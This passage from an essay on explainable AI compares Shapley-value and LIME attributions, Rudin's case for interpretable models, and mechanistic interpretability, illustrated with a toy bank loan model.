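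The 0.333 for the applicant's income is an average over comparisons, most of which involve people unlike her. She could easily misread it as the amount her score would change if she earned more, but removing L alone leaves her score at 0.9.

### Compared with whom?

If we instead compare the same applicant with someone who has a short history but neither of the other facts, the gap is only 0.2, because this person scores 0.7. Switching on low income changes nothing, and switching on the move adds 0.2, in either order. So the move gets the whole 0.2, and income and history get nothing. Both this answer and the earlier one satisfy every axiom. The axioms determine a single answer only after someone has chosen a reference, and they don't help with that choice. Sundararajan and Najmi think the variety of Shapley values in use makes the uniqueness result meaningless as an argument for any one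 of them.

Defenders reply that the choice of reference determines which question the explanation answers. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) draws on psychological research which holds that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. For example, someone puzzled by a B+ wants to know how the essay differs from those that got an A−, not from every essay submitted. Merrick and Taly therefore want the person asking to choose the reference deliberately rather than accept the software's default.

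They tried this on a model of loan defaults trained on Lending Club data. The model had given a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, too high for acceptance. When they compared the borrower with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the borrower with accepted applications only, these features got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts got the largest attribution in both cases (0.10 and 0.11). Anyone who used the first comparison would have concluded that three of the five features had no bearing on the rejection.

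In the loan table, the bank approves two kinds of applicant: those with none of the facts and those who have only moved. Compared with someone who has only moved, income and history get 0.4 each and the move gets 0. If the two kinds are equally common, averaging over them gives 0.367 for income, 0.367 for history and 0.067 for the move. Comparing an applicant with people who were approved seems right if she is asking why she was refused. The person with only a short history was also refused, so comparing her with that person answers a question she is unlikely to have. Sundararajan and Najmi, despite their doubts about uniqueness, also see a use for choosing the reference. It can match the applicant on facts she can't change, such as age, so that all the credit goes to facts she can change.

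I find no flaw in the reply, but it makes the explanation depend on whoever chooses the reference. A bank that preferred to cite a house move could truthfully report that the move accounts for the entire gap, as long as it didn't disclose the reference.

Even a correctly calculated average attribution can hide a feature's influence. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day was the largest single influence in over 60% of the individual comparisons, yet its average attribution was close to zero because its positive and negative values cancelled out.

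The answer also depends on which output someone explains. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) reports that the most important feature, and even the sign of an attribution, can differ depending on whether one explains a model's probability or its yes/no decision. In the loan example, if a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, income and history each get 0.5 against the reference with none of the facts, and the move gets 0 because it never changes a decision.

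Explaining a model with numerical features also requires a choice of axioms. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, moves all the features together in a straight line from the reference to the input and adds up their effects along the way. Sundararajan and Najmi compare it with the Shapley value on the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1 and a reference of zero. Integrated Gradients divides the total of 216 in proportion to the inputs, giving 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, while the Shapley value gives them 170 and 46. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms.

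### Features that occur together

When the reference is a whole population, there are two ways to fill in the features that are switched off, which produce the two kinds of attribution that Chen and colleagues compared. Interventional SHAP draws their values from the whole population, while observational SHAP draws them only from people who have the same values for the features that are switched on. The two methods agree if the features are independent, but otherwise they generally differ.

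Suppose the model uses the rule "refuse if L" from the example of the bank's 1,000 files, in which low income and short history always occur together. Suppose also that half of the borrowers have both, half have neither, and moves are equally common in each half. If a refusal counts as 1, the average output is 0.5 and the applicant's is 1, so the difference to divide among the facts is 0.5. The interventional version assigns all of it to income, the only fact in the rule. The observational version assigns 0.25 each to income and history, because anyone known to have a short history must also have a low income.

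The observational version gives the same attributions to all four rules that fit those files, because it never runs a rule on an applicant unlike those in the files. The interventional version distinguishes "refuse if L" from "refuse if H", but to do this it must run the model on people with a low income and a long history. That combination never occurred in training, and how the model behaves there may not matter in practice.

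Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP observationally but often computed it interventionally, as a shortcut that assumes independent features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the theory of causation to argue that SHAP should have been defined interventionally. They therefore consider later attempts to improve SHAP by bringing its computation closer to the original definition a mistake.

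The observational version gives some strange results. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that recommends every man and no woman. In their made-up population all the good lifters are men, and the observational version credits sex and lifting ability equally, which would hide the discrimination from anyone checking for it. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of ten features, but the observational version also credited the other seven. They also point out that when each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, so all the features get equal credit, whatever the model does with them.

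The gene experiment by Chen and colleagues is a reason to keep the observational version for questions about the world, but the case for the interventional version is stronger for the applicant's question. Researchers still disagree about which to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the observational version as standard, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) argues that it can mislead, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice "a source of controversy".

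### One recipe with many neighbourhoods

LIME came from curve-fitting, SHAP from game theory, and other methods from the study of neural networks. But Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight popular methods all find the linear model with the smallest average error over some set of altered inputs. The methods differ in how they alter the inputs and measure the error.

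| Methods | How the inputs change | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion | features switched off, with different weights on the combinations | the model's outputs |
| C-LIME | random amounts added to the features | the model's outputs |
| SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients | random amounts added, vanishingly small for Vanilla Gradients | the model's slopes |
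| Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | the whole input scaled towards zero, only slightly for Gradient × Input | the model's slopes |

A slope here is the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. Some well-known methods don't fit the scheme, such as Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps for images.

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. However well a simple model matches the black box in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any simple model could achieve.

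For the loan model, the smallest maximum error that a linear formula can achieve is 0.2. The four kinds of applicant who have recently moved can be split into two pairs, "M" with "L, H and M", and "L and M" with "H and M". Any linear formula must give both pairs the same total, because each contains one L, one H and two Ms. The bank's scores add up to 1.0 for one pair and 1.8 for the other. Spread over four kinds of applicant, that difference of 0.8 means the formula is wrong by at least 0.2 for at least one of them. The formula 0.1 + 0.4L + 0.4H + 0.2M is never wrong by more than 0.2.

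Han and colleagues therefore argue that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. They illustrated this with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from data on countries. Methods that switch features off or scale the input worked best when the supposedly unimportant features were set to zero, but SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients worked best when random noise was added instead. Treating explanations as approximations within a neighbourhood gives the methods a common goal and explains why they disagree, but it also makes it harder to rank them by faithfulness.

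### Where the approximation is exact

A local approximation can recover the black box completely if the black box is simple enough. Han and colleagues use this as a sanity check, under which a method should return the black box whenever it belongs to the class of simple models the method fits. For the additive loan model, 0.1 + 0.3L + 0.3H + 0.2M, LIME's regression returns exactly these coefficients with any of the three weightings in the table above, because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere. SHAP returns 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 against the reference with none of the facts.

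Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. The guarantee for SHAP extends to generalized additive models, in which each feature's contribution can follow a curve. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves this for the interventional version, and for the observational version when the features are independent.

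Han and colleagues show that when features are numbers instead of yes/no facts, the versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP they analyse return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value, rather than the coefficient alone. If a model subtracted 0.01 from the score for every thousand dollars of income, someone earning $30,000 would see −0.3. This is income's correct contribution to the score, but not the rate at which the score changes with income. For numerical data, Han and colleagues recommend methods such as SmoothGrad that return the rate itself, and for yes/no data, LIME, Kernel SHAP or Occlusion.

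Günther and colleagues accept these guarantees as reassuring checks but note that people most need explanations for complex models, which the guarantees don't cover. They prove that several popular methods can be uninformative for such models.

The recent defence of the view is more modest than the one from 2016. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey 105 works and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. When two methods disagree, they think it is usually ill-posed to ask which is correct, because the methods' assumptions define different questions. They propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers publish those assumptions along with the numbers. This would mean telling the refused applicant that the figures explain her score, not the decision, and that they compare her with someone for whom none of the three facts is true. On this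 basis, her income and history account for 0.333 each and her move for 0.133. All of that would be accurate, but she would still need to be told that improving her income alone would not get her the loan.

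## The view that the black box should be replaced by a readable model

The bank could spare the applicant these caveats by using a model that people can read. Its own model is simple enough to write out. The score is 0.1 for anyone with an adequate income and a long credit history. For everyone else it is 0.7, plus 0.2 for a recent move. This reproduces all eight scores, and the rule "refuse anyone with a low income or a short history" reproduces all eight decisions. The applicant can see from that rule that she needs both an adequate income and a longer history.

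Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models like this for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She thinks no single definition of an interpretable model fits every field. Usually it is a model whose form has limits that make it useful to someone or keep it consistent with what experts know. For data in tables, the limit is often on size. The bank's rule can take several readable forms:

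| Form | The loan rule in that form | Match with the bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring table | 1 point for low income, 1 for short history; refuse at 1 or more | all eight decisions |
| Short tree | If income is low, refuse. If not, check the history: refuse if short, approve if long | all eight decisions |
| Additive model | 0.20 + 0.35L + 0.35H + 0.15M; refuse above 0.5 | all eight decisions, but scores off by up to 0.25 |

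A computer can learn such models from data if training penalises size as well as error. It then minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where size might be the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best model is computationally hard, but an algorithm called CORELS did so in under a minute for criminal records from Broward County, Florida. It found three rules, which predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On those records, its rates of correct and false predictions were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

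Rudin also includes a five-line scoring table learned from data. For example, it adds one point for two or more prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A total of two points corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years.

### The case against explaining a black box

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong". By an explanation she means a second model that imitates most of what the black box does. If the second model matched the black box for every input, the bank could use it instead. So if the bank still needs the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and people who don't know whether they are in that tenth have little reason to trust it.

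This argument works for explanations that imitate the whole model, but an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "A higher income alone would not have got you the loan" is true of the applicant, even though it doesn't cover anyone else. An imitation can also be useful if its errors are known. Anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree about a particular applicant. For the loan model, one linear formula is always within 0.2 of the model's score, which is close enough for a rough idea but not for a decision near the cut-off. Nobody can check every input to a large model, so the bank could usually estimate how often an imitation of one fails but couldn't guarantee a limit on its error.

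A simple model fitted to a black box's outputs may agree with it about someone for different reasons. Rudin thinks this may have misled the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders could settle this by changing only a defendant's race and rerunning COMPAS, but its owner keeps it secret.

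Some of Rudin's objections would apply even to a perfectly faithful explanation. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to take that into account themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. A readable model would make the omission obvious. Long questionnaires also make mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of answers on a 130-question form, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. When something goes wrong, engineers must troubleshoot both the black box and the model that explains it.

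### Why a simple model might be just as accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate than black boxes, at least for data with meaningful columns such as age or income. This challenges the usual defence of black boxes, that they predict better. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the results, correcting the data and trying again. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box that predicts loan default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data, and one of them, an additive model, won a prize.

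Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data about equally well. She hypothesizes that if this set is large and its members differ widely, it probably contains a simple model. This holds for the bank's 1,000 files, where at least sixteen rules fit perfectly and several can be stated in a few words.

Replacing a black box with a readable model helps future applicants, but people the black box has already turned down still need an explanation of the old model. The bank could switch to "refuse if income is low" without losing any accuracy on its records, but the new rule would not explain why the old model had refused someone.

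The hypothesis could also fail. If one complex model predicts much better than the rest, there may be no simple model that predicts nearly as well. Researchers have to measure how often this happens.

### Recent evidence on the accuracy gap

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public leaderboard for methods that make predictions from tables. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. Methods receive Elo ratings, as in chess, based on how often they beat one another. A standard random forest (a large collection of decision trees) is fixed at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%.

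*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reprints a later version of the leaderboard with 99 methods. The main readable competitor is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that learns a curve for each feature and can add terms for pairs of features. XGBoost, a widely used black box, adds up the outputs of many decision trees. TabAbax is a foundation model trained in advance on synthetic tables. It takes the labelled examples as part of its input and needs no further training.

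| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (tuned) | 949 | 1,027 | 397 |
| EBM (tuned) | 1,220 | 1,268 | 1,105 |
| XGBoost (tuned) | 1,336 | 1,340 | 1,422 |
| TabAbax | 1,676 | 1,647 | 2,024 |

In classification, which includes yes/no decisions like the bank's, XGBoost's rating lead implies that it would beat the EBM about 60% of the time. In regression, where the model predicts a quantity, it would win about 86% of the time, although the EBM's regression rating is quite uncertain. TabAbax would beat the EBM about 90% of the time even in classification, and ten methods rank above TabAbax overall. So Rudin's claim has held up fairly well against the boosted trees she discussed in 2018, but much less well against foundation models.

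Elo ratings measure how often a method wins but not by how much, so the leaderboard also compares each method's error with that of the best method on each dataset. On average, the best method's error is 21% lower than the EBM's, 18% lower than XGBoost's and 35% lower than the linear model's. By this measure, the EBM is close to XGBoost, but both leave considerable room for improvement.

The averages cover very different cases. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The EBM and XGBoost both reached 0.8430, and a foundation model reached 0.8440. The EBM computed scores for 88,413 survey respondents in 0.1 seconds, while the foundation model needed over 19 minutes on a graphics processor. By contrast, on one dataset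 in *XNNTab* (2025), a decision tree reached a macro F1 (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.448, against 0.638 for XGBoost. On another, logistic regression reached 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716.

Interactions between features explain some of this variation. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many features. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports that in predicting bicycle rentals, a linear model had a typical error of 141.9 rentals, an EBM with one curve per feature had 99.8, and an EBM that also included pairs of features had 49.4. On diabetes data, the same three models had nearly identical AUCs of 0.825, 0.829 and 0.831.

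The choice of readable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at regression, but no method was consistently best at classification. Methods that look for the smallest possible model also took much longer to train. A bank would therefore have to try several readable models on its own data before concluding that it needs a black box.

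### Explaining a black box or fitting an additive model

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared the two approaches on the same data. They reasoned that a good explanation of a model should be enough to work out the model's predictions. For SHAP, they averaged the attributions from many training cases into a curve for each feature, showing how the attribution changes with the feature's value. To predict a new case, they read one number off each curve and added these numbers to a constant. Only the constant is fitted to the target, so the result depends almost entirely on the explanation.

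They applied this to four kinds of black box on 13 real datasets. The SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions on new cases, and curves derived from LIME reproduced 54%. Shuffling the values within each SHAP curve made the predictions worse than always guessing the black box's average output, which confirms that the share of variation reproduced depends on what the explanation contains.

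They also measured how well each predictor forecast the actual outcomes, using AUC on the datasets with yes/no outcomes:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Predictor built from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Predictor built from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these figures count somewhat against Rudin's view, although they don't claim to settle the debate. The bank could keep the more accurate black box, and people would learn nearly as much about the outcomes from its explanations as from an additive model.

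But the same figures can support her. The predictor built from SHAP is also an additive model, and it did slightly worse than the one fitted directly. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining advantage to interactions between features, which additive explanations cannot convey. So the explanation leaves out what makes the black box more accurate. If a lender can accept an AUC of 0.900 instead of 0.917, it can show people the model that makes the decisions.

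The bank's loan model is readable, but an additive explanation is the wrong form for it. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the SHAP curves give 0.20 + 0.35L + 0.35H + 0.15M, the additive model from the first table. This reproduces only 67% of the variation in the scores, while the short rule at the start of this section reproduces all of it.

The study began as Selbæk's bachelor thesis at Oslo Metropolitan University. It measures how much information an explanation conveys, not how much a person understands. The paper acknowledges that a method that spread its information over forty features could score well and still be useless to a reader.

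### When a readable model is not readable

The same objection applies to models that count as interpretable because of their form. An additive model with twenty features and a term for every pair has 210 curves and surfaces to inspect. Rudin herself cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Koike points out that EBMs often learn such irregular shapes that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. His alternative uses 15 simple hills and valleys, each involving at most two features. On the bicycle data its error was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for the EBM without pair terms and 49.4 for the EBM with them.

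Even a short formula can mislead. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, warns that the data may not determine a single set of curves, and urges restraint in calling such models interpretable. In the bank's 1,000 files, low income and short history always occur together, so each past borrower gets the same score from 0.1 + 0.3L + 0.3H + 0.2M as from 0.1 + 0.6L + 0.2M. Only the first formula uses credit history, so reading either one would not show whether history matters for repayment. Rudin sees an advantage in having several good models, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) addresses how to make that choice for users with different needs.

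Rudin accepts a long model if each person gets a short reason. A bank might have hundreds of grounds for refusal, each a combination of a few facts, and show an applicant just one that applies to her. This needs more care than Rudin suggests, because several grounds can apply at once. The loan rule has two, and both apply to the refused applicant. If the bank mentioned only her income, its reason would be true and sufficient for refusal, but she could find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused because of her history. To prevent this, the bank would have to tell her every ground that applies.

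A simple model can also be secret. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS indicates that people could interpret it if its owner published it. But a company can hardly charge for a three-rule list that anyone can copy, and outsiders can easily reconstruct a very simple model from its outputs, so the owner has a reason to make it more complicated. Rudin sees policy as the only way around this, and suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

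### Images and language

A limit on the number of features makes little sense for images, since no single pixel means much. Rudin describes a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images and adds up the similarities to classify it. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. The comparisons are steps in the computation, so people can see them without a separate explanation. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on, although the measure of similarity is learned and may be hard to interpret.

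Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible (*Position*, 2026). But they acknowledge that many modern models, including large language models, have no known form that is interpretable by design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Rudin's objections to those methods still apply, even though she has no interpretable replacement to offer for these models.

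## The view that an explanation should describe the computation inside

There is no human-readable substitute for a large language model, but researchers who have a copy of the model can look inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the steps by which a network turns an input into an output. On this view, an explanation is good only if it describes those steps correctly.

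The loan model shows what there is to gain. Suppose the bank's engineers know that one of two programs produces the eight scores:

- The income-first program checks the applicant's income. If it is low, the program returns 0.7, plus 0.2 for a recent move, and stops. It reads the credit history only if the income is adequate.
- The history-first program does the same with income and history swapped.

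Both programs give every applicant the same score, so neither queries nor SHAP values could show which one the bank uses. But the income-first program would refuse this applicant because of her low income, without reading her history, while the history-first program would refuse her because of her short history. The table of eight scores doesn't show which reason applies because it lists only the model's outputs, not how the model computes them.

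Knowing the program still doesn't tell her what to do next, since a better-paid job alone would not get her the loan under either program. Even in a program of a few lines, what produced an output can differ from what would change it.

Trained networks can also behave identically but differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small networks that read a string of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far is odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The study looked in each network for the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer. It tested a group by replacing the units' activations (the numbers they output) with those from a different string and counting how often the network's output changed to match. The smallest group that met a 90% threshold on this test had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

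### The explanation already in the network

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi make the philosophical case for this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They object to treating a network as an oracle, which people can trust only on its track record. A network that does well on new cases must have picked up some regularity in its training data, and that regularity is now part of its internal structure. They call the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of this structure its "ur-explanation". Researchers can therefore look for an explanation inside the network instead of inventing a story that fits its outputs.

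This view gives faithfulness a stricter meaning. An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. The income-first program is behaviourally faithful to the history-first program but not explanatorily faithful, because its intermediate steps are different.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. It has to concern the network itself, not the software around it. The things it mentions have to exist in the network. It has to trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and it has to make predictions that could turn out false. A SHAP value fails the third condition because it relates outputs to inputs and leaves out everything in between.

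They also borrow three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents something, such as a recent move. The pattern must carry information about moves. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. And when researchers add the pattern to a run for someone who hasn't moved, the network must treat that person as someone who has. The last two tests require intervening in the network, which is easier than intervening in what most sciences study, because researchers can set any activation to an exact value and repeat the experiment as often as they like.

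People might still be unable to follow such an explanation. Some of a network's unnamed features might matter to the computation but be impossible for any human to grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, and their principle of explanatory optimism is the assumption that few or none exist. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of such a system, given enough time and good explanations, while in its weak form they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restrict both forms to intelligences of a certain "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define.

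They present the principle as a conjecture without arguing for it, though they think the field could not succeed if even the weak form were false. That seems right if the goal is to understand whole networks. Even if the weak form were false, researchers might still explain some outputs, those that happen to depend on familiar concepts.

### Two ways to look for a mechanism

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies for finding the computation inside a network. One starts with the network, and the other starts with a guess about the algorithm.

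In the first strategy, researchers look for a circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs and carries out the behaviour by itself. They remove everything else, run what remains and compute

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree ÷ all inputs)

An error of zero means the circuit reproduces the network perfectly. The researchers then interpret the circuit's neurons. For a loan network, they might propose that a certain neuron is active when the applicant has a low income or a short history. The interpretation is consistent if running the network and then translating the result into these terms gives the same result as translating first and then running the proposed algorithm.

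The second strategy starts by writing down an algorithm. For the loan model, it might be:

1. Set B to 1 if the applicant has a low income or a short history, and otherwise to 0.
2. Return 0.1 if B is 0. If B is 1, return 0.7, plus 0.2 for a recent move.

Researchers then look for neurons that hold B. To test a group of neurons, they run the network on the refused applicant, for whom B is 1, and record the group's activations. Then they run it on someone who has only moved and normally scores 0.1, replacing the group's activations with the recorded ones. If the group holds B, the score should rise to 0.9. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

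This test can reveal a wrong guess that looking at outputs alone could not. If the group responded only to short histories, activations from an applicant with a low income but not a short history would leave the second person's score at 0.1, while the algorithm predicts 0.9.

### Thousands of perfect explanations

Méloux and colleagues asked whether these tests lead to a single answer. They chose a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

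Of all the possible circuits, 85 had an error of zero. The team then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543. The true number is higher, since the search did not cover interpretations that spread one gate over several neurons.

The second strategy did no better. For networks of this depth, the team's method lists 56 algorithms that compute XOR. The team tried only two of them on this network, and both could be mapped onto its neurons with perfect interchange accuracy. Together they had 159 such mappings, even after the team discarded any that were part of a broader one.

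Two different accounts of a network can both be correct. One account might describe a group of neurons as counting how many of the facts L and H are true, and another might describe the same group as detecting whether at least one is. These accounts are compatible because the second is a coarser version of the first. But the XOR accounts often can't be reconciled in this way. For example, one standard way to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1 and rule out the case where both are. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

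| Inputs | Method 1: at least one / both | Method 2: only first / only second | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

Halfway through, method 1 no longer distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1) but still distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1), while method 2 does the opposite. Neither method is a coarser version of the other, so they describe different computations. Méloux and colleagues also treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, since the different locations imply different causal paths.

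The network may use both methods at once, in different neurons. If so, an account that presents either method as the mechanism is incomplete, and a perfect test score did not reveal this. The totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because the 85 circuits need not be the smallest possible and some may be others with a few unnecessary parts added.

The team repeated the search on many networks trained on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

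They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and searched its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. The first layers were too big to search, but any valid circuit there could continue into any of the ones at the end. The whole network therefore has at least 3,209 valid circuits, unless the first layers contain none, in which case it has none.

### Does there have to be one right account?

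Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that a network's ur-explanation is unique. They borrow an argument from the philosophy of science that it would be a miracle if theories far from the truth kept making accurate new predictions. Similarly, an account that predicts a network's activations at layer after layer is probably close to what the network does. This is a good reason to think there is real structure to describe, but it doesn't show that only one simplified description fits. The full trace of a computation is unique, but a useful explanation leaves out most of the trace, and there are many ways to do that.

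Méloux and colleagues consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, it may not matter that others would work too. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities and predict the same results. How well this argument works depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who needs to predict the loan scores can use either the income-first or the history-first program, but the applicant can't use them interchangeably if she wants to know which of the two facts the bank acted on.

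Stricter tests could also rule out some of the competing explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the simplest case, in which an input feeds two internal nodes and either is enough to produce the output. The same situation arises with the bank's 1,000 past files, where low income and short history always occur together. Suppose a network has one node that detects low income and another that detects short history, and it refuses a loan if either is on. On the past files, a circuit with only the income node, a circuit with only the history node, and a circuit with both would all make every decision correctly.

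Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between the two single-node circuits, and no rule that treats them alike can break it. Researchers can instead test the circuits by intervening on the network. If they force the income node on for a borrower with neither problem, the network refuses the loan, but the circuit with only the history node predicts approval. Forcing the history node on rules out the circuit with only the income node in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in both tests.

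In this example, the researcher already knows which nodes to force. In a large network, finding the interventions that would distinguish the candidates is an unsolved problem. Perfect interchange accuracy didn't single out one account of the XOR network either. Méloux and colleagues suggest the stricter requirement that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out.

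A related proposal is to rank the accounts that pass. *Evaluating Explanations*, also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, begins with two research teams who gave apparently valid accounts of the same model that contradict each other. It lists "explanatory virtues" that make an account more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, success on data that nobody had when they devised the account, and unification, which means explaining many observations together. It also turns Deutsch's idea of being hard to vary into a formula:

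log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this number. By these standards, explanations based on circuits do well at making testable causal claims but poorly at unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and no general laws predict which circuits a network will have.

*Evaluating Explanations* rates compact proofs most highly. This method turns an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a higher figure. For example, checking every case for a loan model that takes in twenty yes/no facts would require more than a million runs. If an explanation establishes that seventeen of those facts have no path to the output, eight runs are enough. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this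 way for much larger networks.

Explanatory virtues can justify preferring one explanation to another, but they don't always identify a single best one. The formula for hard-to-vary explanations can have many maxima, and different measures of simplicity may rank the same explanations differently.

All of these networks are toys, and a large model trained on varied data may allow fewer rival accounts. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale. The number of rival accounts fell when a network learned several gates, which offers some hope, but it grew with network size.

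### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

A mechanistic finding can also be an artefact of the method. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was common at the time. The analysis identified parts of the fish's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. It had tested so many parts that some were bound to match by chance, and it had not corrected for that.

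The equivalent for neural networks is an untrained network, whose parameters are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects reports that saliency maps, circuit searches and tests of causal alignment can all produce plausible explanations of such networks. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label, can do so too.

The proposed safeguard is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and compare the results. If B is the number of copies, the probability of doing this well by luck is estimated as

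p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) ÷ (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine copies matched the real network, p would be 10/101, or about 0.1, which most researchers would not accept as evidence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries this on probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Researchers often take a successful probe as a sign that the network has learned the property. The tests used the language models BERT and a small version of Pythia.

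| Property | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | every layer does better | no layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | every layer does better | only the middle layers do better |
| Where a place is on the map (Pythia) | even the initial word representations do better | the final layers do better |

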